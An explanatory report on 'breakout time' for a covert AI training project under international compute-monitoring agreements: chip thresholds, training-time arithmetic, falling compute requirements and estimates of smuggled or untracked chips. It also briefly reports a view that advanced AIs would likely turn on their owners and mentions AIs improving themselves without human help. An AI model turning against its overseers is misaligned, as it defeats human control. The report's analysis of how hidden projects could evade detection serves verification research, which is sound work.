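# Breakout time under compute monitoring: how long a secret AI training project could go unnoticed, and what follows for the response

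## What compute monitoring watches, and where the idea of breakout time comes from

In arms control, breakout time is the time from the start of a violation until the violator has what the other parties meant to deny it. The term was first used for nuclear weapons, where it usually meant the weeks or months a state would need to make enough material for one bomb. Writers on AI governance have applied it to newer proposals in which states agree to limit the training of the most advanced AI systems and check on each other by monitoring the specialised chips used for training. Such a limit protects its parties only if they notice a violation and respond before the violator benefits from it.

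Two groups have worked this out at length. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. The other proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), is a year-by-year scenario usually known by its subtitle, Plan A.

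### Chips, operations and thresholds

Today's AI models are neural networks. A very long list of numbers, called weights, determines what a network produces from a given input. To train a network, a computer runs an example through it, measures how far the output was from the right one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process through trillions of words of text. This work consists of multiplications and additions, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run is the total number of these operations. By 2025 the largest runs had passed 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros.

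The usual yardstick for computing power is Nvidia's H100, a chip made for AI work that performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision (each number takes up sixteen binary digits). Analysts state the computing power of other chips, or of a whole building full of them, in H100-equivalents. One H100 at full speed would take about three thousand years to perform 10^26 operations, so developers connect thousands of chips. These chips have to exchange results constantly, so they mostly sit side by side in data centres with large supplies of electricity and cooling. People in the field use "compute" for both the size of a job, counted in operations, and the capacity to do it, counted in chips.

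A training threshold is a number of operations above which an agreement bans a training run or requires the developer to report it. It is used as a proxy for what the finished model can do, which is people's actual concern. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The count also has to allow for numerical precision, because an H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. They therefore count either the raw total or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

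Chips are well suited to monitoring, mostly for physical reasons. Only a few companies design them, and only a few factories, such as TSMC's in Taiwan, can make them, as Scott Alexander notes in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisory board, says that inspectors can measure compute in several workable ways and that a small number of companies hold much of it. In a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report an estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that their owners could declare.

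A better training method is harder to monitor than chips, because it can fit in a paper or a conversation and draws no power. Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, which they find somewhat reassuring. Even so, an interview is much weaker evidence than a count of chips.

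Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the chips that train models also run finished ones for customers (called inference), so a monitor who knows where every chip is must still find out what it is doing. Monitoring therefore involves two jobs. One is to check that declared data centres, which states have reported and opened to inspection, do only what their owners say. The other is to make sure there are no hidden data centres, which should have been declared but were not.

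### The nuclear original

Nuclear inspectors have the same two jobs. Nearly every state must declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks the declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. To decide how often to check, the agency had to work out how fast a cheating state could act. It began with the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency takes the conversion time into account when it sets its timeliness goal, which is its target for how quickly to notice that a significant quantity is missing.

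| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The match is loose, since for metal the agency could meet its goal and still detect the violation about three weeks after the violator had its bomb parts.

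The term "breakout time" entered everyday politics with the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. American officials used it to mean the time Iran would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the time to build the bomb itself. Before the deal, they estimated it at two or three months, and they wanted to extend it to about a year. Iran therefore agreed to remove about two thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and to give up nearly all of its enriched stock. It kept a working civilian programme, but turning that into a weapons programme would take longer. The United States left the deal in 2018.

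That calculation concerned known plants. A state that expels the inspectors and starts enriching there commits an open breakout, which the rest of the world learns of almost immediately. A covert breakout takes place at hidden sites, or through hidden use of known ones, and inspectors have had more trouble detecting it. Baker (2023) reviewed the record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The IAEA's older system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system greatly. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest systems that governments have widely adopted since. That is encouraging, but only a few states are known to have made serious attempts to evade those systems, and the record would not include a programme that nobody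 found.

An open AI breakout would be faster than a covert one, because the state could use every chip in its declared data centres, while a covert project has only the chips its owner kept back. Scher and colleagues accept that their detection methods do nothing to prevent an open breakout. They rely on sanctions to stop one and, if those fail, on other ways of disrupting the project. Their draft leaves AI chips in place to serve customers, and a government could turn them to training. They concede that this might make breakout time too short. If the parties instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

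### Where the comparison fails

Baker thinks the nuclear precedent applies fairly well to training that needs thousands of specialised chips, provided that governments and companies prepare, above all by developing ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. The precedent does not apply in some respects that directly affect breakout time.

Chips can be used for one training run after another, whereas plutonium is used in only one bomb. A small number of chips running for a long time can also do the same work as a large number running briefly, so there is no significant quantity of chips. The closest equivalent to the 8 kilograms of plutonium is a number of operations, and chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

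Unlike nuclear material, the weights produced by a training run are a file that costs almost nothing to copy or move. Nuclear accounting looks for missing material, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A violator could also start from a copy of an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, many of them free to download. They see no way to stop people from using these models and try only to prevent large amounts of further training. The AI Futures Project advises against publishing the weights of frontier models because a covert project could use them to attempt an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AIs build better AIs, according to a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*.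 As Astral Codex Ten describes it, Plan A would also keep data centres' outside connections so slow that smuggling the weights out over the network would take decades. Slower connections would not affect copies already in circulation.

Probably the most important difference is that the amount of compute needed keeps falling, while the IAEA has used the same figure for plutonium, 8 kilograms, for decades. Researchers keep finding methods that reach a given AI capability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues take the historical rate to be a factor of three a year. If the plutonium figure fell at that rate, 8 kilograms would become about 33 grams in five years. Progress is also uneven. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

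Chips improve at the same time, so any estimate of breakout time for AI should state the date it applies to. Alexander concludes on Astral Codex Ten that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, a deal between states that distrust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers will probably discover and publish a method efficient enough for modest hardware, in which case rules for giant data centres would achieve little more than a delay. Others replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that about 90% of such progress depends on large amounts of compute anyway. The exchange did not settle how fast methods would improve under an agreement, and there is no experience to go by.

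One difference, however, could make cheating less attractive with AI than with nuclear weapons. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says that a nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to go off on its owner, whereas under current conditions advanced AIs would more likely than not turn on theirs. A government that did not believe this would still see only the gains from cheating.

### What monitoring exists now

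Very little of this monitoring exists. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the US government, along with their security and risk-management practices, from October 2023 until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari). It also asked owners to report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s.

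The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A company whose general-purpose model reaches it, or is going to, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. This duty has applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission can impose fines from August 2026. Like the American rule, it relies on developers to report their own runs. No inspector routinely visits data centres to count chips, so an unreported run might well go undetected.

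In May 2025, US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which proposed that export-controlled AI chips have a way to confirm their location, mainly to catch smuggling. This would help a treaty monitor find chips, but not learn what they are being used for.

No international agreement limits training compute or obliges states to declare their data centres. In September 2026, fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). In October, Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) was still considering what pressure might bring Beijing to accept a deal on the pace of development. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty does not exist, and Plan A puts its own chances, or those of something like it, at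 5 to 20%.

### The MIRI draft and Plan A

Scher and colleagues want nobody to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe, which they think could take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025. It would also cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 FLOP and these limits, a developer would submit code and data in advance, use only techniques from an approved list, and wait for written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission.

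The hardware rules are meant to make those thresholds enforceable. Any connected set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared data centre. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters, and would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The limit is set at 16 H100s because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the banned amount of computing. Scher and colleagues expect a limit that low to be hard to enforce, and describe their figures in general as best guesses. To keep up with algorithmic progress, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency. After 30 days, the change would need approval from the executive council, on which both powers sit.

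Plan A (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) is a scenario offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. It delays superintelligence to 2040 and uses the time to make it safe. The United States and China make a deal in 2029, declare their computing infrastructure and pause all new training. Training then resumes under a shared limit on capability, which both countries raise together until they pause again in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them into data centres that the other side can audit. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips. They assume that China has hidden the remaining 1.5% and is using it to train the most dangerous military AI it can.

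Plan A also includes an unusual response to open breakout. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that compute would keep growing during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute. The two powers would therefore build their new data centres within each other's reach, with China building in Canada and America in Mongolia. The theory is that each would destroy its own chips rather than let the other take them.

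Scher and colleagues would ban research on better training methods, so that the compute needed for a dangerous model stops falling. The AI Futures Project would instead make all AI research public, so that each country can see what the others are doing. But publishing research also gives any hidden project the same methods, which is one of the main reasons Plan A tries to get its progress from more chips and as little as possible from better algorithms.

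## What counts as a breakout, and how long the computing takes

Under the Iran deal, a breakout was complete once Iran had enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, an amount that could be measured in kilograms. Writers on AI use at least three different end points. A secret project with 10,000 chips might reach one of them in three days and another only after ten years.

### Three end points

A finished training run above the threshold is the easiest end point to define and a clear breach, but the violator may gain very little from it. A state that secretly finished a 10^24 FLOP run with today's methods, enough to break Scher and colleagues' ban, would probably have a worse model than some it could download for free.

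Matching the best permitted model is harder, and the difficulty depends on when the agreement begins. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, so every year without a freeze increases the compute a secret project would need.

Governments presumably fear a decisive lead most. Scher and colleagues describe breakout in similar terms, as an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a pause between two rival powers. In one case, a secret advance by the leading country counts as decisive once it amounts to 12 months of full-speed progress. Gan assumes this threshold rather than estimating it.

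*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, measures breakout time as the time needed to get from the best permitted model to AI that is gravely dangerous in itself, because it can improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack. The post recommends setting the permitted level so that breakout would take two to three years, mainly because the estimates are so uncertain that three years might really be one. It also points out that better models speed up research on their successors, so going from 80% to 100% of the way takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. A permitted level could therefore be too high even if it is harmless in itself.

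### The arithmetic of a training run

The time for a run comes from a single division:

time = operations needed ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so 10^24 operations take 250,000 seconds, or just under three days.

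| H100-equivalents | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

Scher and colleagues would leave at most 16 chips unmonitored. They estimate that 16 chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, which are shorter times than those in the table. They assume the faster 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. A cautious monitor should probably use the shorter times, since a capable violator might achieve them.

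The choice of threshold matters even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name a compute threshold. The outright bans begin anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so 10,000 chips could reach the lowest threshold in three days but would need eight years to reach the highest. Two of the proposals, both with a ban at 10^27 FLOP, also cap processing speed, one at 10^19 operations a second and the other at 10^20. If the caps refer to peak speed, hardware at the higher cap would take 290 days to reach the banned total, and hardware at the lower cap would take eight years. A speed cap therefore guarantees a minimum breakout time, but only for hardware that complies with it.

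A project with 10,000 chips takes three days to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP, about what it took to match the largest models of 2025 with that year's methods, takes 290 days.

A decisive lead would take much longer. A project with 10,000 chips has about a hundredth of a leading developer's research compute. In Gan's model, the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, so the project would move at about a tenth of the speed and need more than ten years to make 12 months of full-speed progress. The figure of a hundredth is based on estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, that the world has around 20 million H100-equivalents and that OpenAI was using 10 to 15% of the total at the end of 2025. It also relies on Gan's assumption that a developer at full speed puts half its compute into making models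 more capable. Gan assumes the square root too, and a different exponent would change the answer a great deal.

### From bare ground to a working model

These times are for one run that succeeds at the first attempt, but developers do not work that way. Epoch AI compared final training runs with all research and development compute at OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final runs accounted for less than half at all three. At OpenAI, the rest went to work such as scaling experiments, basic research and generating synthetic data. A secret project with the same habits would need at least twice the operations of its final run, so 290 days would become at least 580. Copying other developers' methods does not remove the need for this extra compute. MiniMax and Z.ai can learn from richer rivals but still use much more compute for experiments than for final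 runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

The project needs chips before it can run any experiments. 10,000 H100s would cost roughly $310 million at Scher and colleagues' price of about $500,000 for 16. The building, power and cooling might add $150 million, based on the ratio for very large sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* ($14 billion of other costs to $30 billion of hardware). Few governments with an AI programme would find that prohibitive. Supply could be a bigger problem, since Epoch AI noted that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. If an agreement also tracked every new chip from the factory, a covert project would have few chips beyond those its owner had already kept back.

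Then the chips need a building with enough power. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. For the very largest sites, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports just over a year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the largest sites at under two years from empty land to operation.

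A data centre can be ready sooner than this. By xAI's account, quoted in BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the company fitted out its Colossus data centre in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis in 122 days, after others had told it to expect 24 months. Other projects take longer than their owners announce. In October 2024 the developer Khazna said that a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it moved the first phase to December 2026 and said the steel structures were complete, but satellite images showed the frame still nearing completion in August. A site for 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts, a tenth of Ajman's power, so these lead times may be too long for it.

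After construction, the project runs experiments, completes the final training run, and then uses the model. Running the model takes chips, and a project with a fixed stock has to divert them from training the next model. How long it takes to put the model to use depends on the purpose. A cyberattack might follow within days, but an advantage in weapons would take longer because it also requires factories.

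The detection clock starts with the first act that breaks a rule, so how many of these stages it covers depends on the rules. If an agreement restricts only large training runs, a state may lawfully collect chips, build the site and run small experiments, and the clock starts when it launches the forbidden run. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the clock starts much earlier, because having an undeclared cluster above the size limit is a violation once the registration period is over, and so is most research on better training methods.

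In the earlier example of 10,000 chips and a target of 10^26 FLOP, breakout takes 290 days counted from the start of the final run. If the state has a finished, undeclared site on the day registration closes, breakout takes at least 580 days from that day, because the count then includes the experiments. If the state starts building only after that day and needs 18 months, the total is about three years. The building period is also some of the most useful time for a monitor, because construction is hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists lists eight stages, from site clearing to commissioning, that analysts can use to follow a project's progress. A state that built its site before signing has already completed this period.

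### Falling compute requirements

All of these times shrink as methods improve. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), gives the usual estimate that the compute language models needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the same chips would need half as long after eight months and an eighth as long after two years. The 290-day run would then take 36 days, and the 16 chips that need five years to reach the capability that 10^24 FLOP gives today would need seven and a half months.

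Better methods affect the end points differently. They do not shorten the time needed for 10^24 operations, which take 10,000 chips three days in any year, but they make the resulting model more capable. A fixed threshold therefore permits increasingly dangerous models. To keep banning the same capability, the parties would have to lower the threshold from 10^24 to about 10^23 FLOP within two years. They would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters. If methods improve threefold a year, that limit would fall from 16 chips to less than one in three years.

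A violator can also gain by waiting. If better methods halve the computing needed every eight months, any run that would take longer than about 11.5 months (the halving time divided by the natural logarithm of 2) would finish sooner if started later. A violator with 16 chips and a job that would take five years with today's methods would finish soonest by waiting 19 months and then training for 11.5, a total of about two and a half years. This works only if methods keep improving at that rate and the violator can obtain them.

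Newer estimates of the rate are mostly higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists three with halving times of six to eight months (about 2.8- to 4-fold a year), and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. For each level of capability, it fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The median of these lines gave 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. The post's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews the literature and gives a rough estimate of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to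 50.

Applied to the 290-day run, these rates lead to very different worlds.

| Fall in compute needed, per year | Halving time | The 290-day run, two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 72 days |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 32 days |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 3 days |
| 16-fold | 3 months | 27 hours |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 2 hours |

The lower rows may be unreliable because there are few models to compare and developers often keep their training compute secret. Comparing just two models can be misleading. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as a monthly trend would imply that methods improve 5^12-fold, or about 240 million times, a year, a mistake that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns against.

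The fastest estimates also measure catching up, or how little compute a later model needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached. Some of that efficiency comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early case that Ho cites, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation could greatly shorten the time to match the best permitted model. It should help much less in gaining a decisive lead, because a project ahead of everyone else has no better model to copy.

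### Whether better methods need more chips

A covert project is likely to be small, so it matters whether new methods help small runs as much as large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced the modern components of a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. The changes they tested explained less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations, whose effects they estimated from the literature, added less than another tenfold.

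They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they attribute 88% of the improvement they can account for (on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, both of which bring larger gains in bigger runs.

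If they are right, much of what looks like steady invention comes from larger compute budgets, and a project stuck at a small scale would gain far less than the headline rates imply. The evidence is only suggestive, because their largest experiments used around 10^18 FLOP and the conclusion concerns runs 100,000 times larger. Ho finds the argument plausible. But partly because models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, Ho thinks a good part of the progress comes from better training data, which a small project could also use.

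Finding a new method takes much less compute than exploiting it fully. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the hardware used to develop each. Researchers limited to 8 H100s could have produced half of them. The compute needed for the more demanding innovations doubles every year, so a cap might restrict innovation more in future. Still, Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, which supports Scher and colleagues' case for restricting research as well.

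*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* suggests the opposite. In its model, if compute for training and experiments grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. A freeze on compute would then slow improvements in methods for everyone, including violators. The authors concede that the model assumes there can be no runaway in which AIs improve their own software without extra chips.

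An agreement might slow the discovery of new methods but still leave companies holding unpublished ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an adversary who obtained these methods through theft or a leak could save years of work. A single leak could suddenly shorten a hidden project's breakout time without any change in its chips that a monitor could detect.

### Three hard cases

If spies copy the weights of the best permitted model, the violator matches that model immediately, without a training run. No breakout has occurred if the term means crossing the threshold. If it means gaining a decisive lead, the theft saves the violator some time, and the time remaining depends on how many chips it has. A cluster of 16 chips would take six months to reach Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models, and a cluster of 10,000 chips would take seven hours.

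*AI breakout time* proposes destroying the weights of the most advanced models at the start of a pause so that no one can steal them. A secret project could still start from the best published models, which the post placed six to eight months behind the leading closed ones in September 2026. The post also treats the starting model and the number of chips as partly interchangeable, so a pause that permits a stronger model might keep the same breakout time if it halves the number of chips anyone may hold.

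A state that expels inspectors gives up secrecy but can use all its declared chips. With a million H100-equivalents, a twentieth of the world's total, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take three days and one of 10^27 about a month. Chips in different cities do not work well as a single machine, so a real run would take longer. The state would still need to run experiments, though it could run many at once. If it had as much compute as a leading developer, Gan's 12 months would be the estimate for reaching a decisive lead. A careful government would prepare its code and data and finish its small experiments before expelling inspectors, so the world would see only the last part of the breakout.

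The hardest case to classify is a project that only runs existing models, on a large scale. The formula doesn't help here, because the number of training operations is zero. Yet models often do better with more computing time per question, and a state could set thousands of copies to work on weapons or on AI research itself. This would be legal under a treaty that covers only training, but Scher and colleagues' draft makes it a violation if the chips are undeclared or the copies work on forbidden research. They acknowledge that their framework focuses on training and that controls on inference would have to be more invasive, which is one reason they want to stop before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research.

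How far such a project could get depends on whether extra researchers can make up for missing chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) studies this using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In the version of its model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra researchers hardly make up for missing chips, and even a large hidden workforce of AI researchers would spend most of its time waiting for results. If small experiments are good enough, the project could go much faster.

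Running the AI researchers would also use chips that their experiments need. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for inference and for training as separate bottlenecks, any of which could hold up progress. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even with plenty of all three, there may be a limit to how well millions of virtual researchers can divide up a problem and combine the results.

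## How many chips could be kept out of sight

Breakout time depends above all on how many chips a secret project has. Nobody has counted hidden chips directly, so estimates come from smuggling cases, sales records and modelling. They range from a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents to about three million, far more than the 10,000 in the earlier examples.

Before an agreement, a violator can buy chips without telling any monitor and set some aside. Afterwards, it has to take them from a monitored supply or make them itself, which is much harder, so a covert project will probably start with most of the chips it will ever have.

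### Chips smuggled into China

The best evidence on how many chips can leave the known supply comes from smuggling despite US export controls, which have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time and a third of China's, roughly as much as the American developer xAI had.

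Epoch AI estimated the total number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, by counting diversions from the legitimate supply outside China and by counting resales inside China. The two counts should roughly agree, because a smuggled chip has to be diverted and then reach a buyer.

Epoch AI listed the chip diversions from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or journalists had described. They involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.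 In the Supermicro case, prosecutors explicitly claim only that $510 million worth of servers arrived there.

Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for these doubts, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling. The scaling is largely guesswork. Epoch assumed that authorities and reporters have found about 25% of diverted chips, with a 90% interval from 10% to 80%. It based this partly on an analogy with detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The resulting median is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

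For resales, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. Chinese law does not forbid selling the restricted chips, so reporters can find sellers fairly easily. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. Because sellers' volumes vary enormously, Epoch generally assumed a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year for each. It also added about a fifth for chips that buyers import without a middleman. The median estimate is 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

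The combined interval is narrower than either of these, partly because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two estimates. Epoch AI points out that this method narrows the range and raises the median. The narrowing would be justified if the errors were independent, but both estimates rely to some extent on the same reporting. Earlier estimates from the Center for a New American Security (140,000 chips in 2024 alone) and the newsletter ChinaTalk (452,000 H100-equivalents in total) fall in a similar range, but this is only weak confirmation because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the Center's work.

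Newer evidence suggests a larger total. In *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a world total of just over 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be about two million H100-equivalents, above the top of Epoch AI's interval. But the SemiAnalysis figure covers most of another year and relies partly on private data.

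The public part of their evidence is a gap in trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships its servers, while China records where its imports were made. China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Some of these are ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the machines arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and Nanos and colleagues think only AI hardware can explain that price. They put the value at $11 billion or more in 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar gap for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports.

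Investigators can also trace some of the routes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to follow restricted chips through universities, Southeast Asian intermediaries and an importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips, the same amount Megaspeed reportedly imported.

A treaty monitor would not necessarily miss a smuggled chip. The smugglers hid these chips from the United States, which has no right to inspect Chinese data centres, and many of the buyers seem to be ordinary companies. Under an agreement, Beijing could declare the chips. If it did not, the United States would have no reliable sales record to check the declaration against. A state project might also be harder to trace than the smugglers, who have to advertise for customers.

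Investigators often learn about smuggling after it has happened, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. These discoveries help a monitor estimate how many chips are missing, but by then the chips could be anywhere.

### Chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the world's supply of frontier AI chips instead of individual cases. Using Epoch AI's data, they count 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million have an identifiable corporate owner. (They write "chips", but the total matches Epoch AI's estimates in H100-equivalents.) Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They take that as a rough upper limit on the size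 of the largest hidden cluster.

Monitoring is easier because a few companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The figure of a million is a judgement about what further tracing would achieve, and it is based on estimates rather than an inventory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates total sales from company earnings, analysts' figures and press reports, then assigns the chips to the main buyers. It puts the rest in a category called "Other", for which Epoch AI has no comprehensive breakdown. A 5% error in the total would amount to a million chips.

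A chip's location may also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has located the data centres that house only about 15% of the 20.2 million chips, although it looked only for the largest sites. Chips with a known buyer can still go missing, as the Megaspeed case suggests. A government could also order companies on its territory to hand over chips before registration, so the 1.1 million attributed to China are another possible source. A hidden stock could therefore exceed a million chips. But the chips without known owners are probably scattered among many buyers in many countries, and it is unlikely that any single state could collect them all.

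### Plan A's estimate for 2029

Those estimates describe the world of 2025 and 2026. By the time of an agreement there would probably be many more chips, and a government that expected the agreement could prepare. The AI Futures Project models this in a supplement to Plan A on covert projects. Its main estimate is that a competent Chinese effort beginning a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate is taken here from a reader's quotation in the comments on a follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*.

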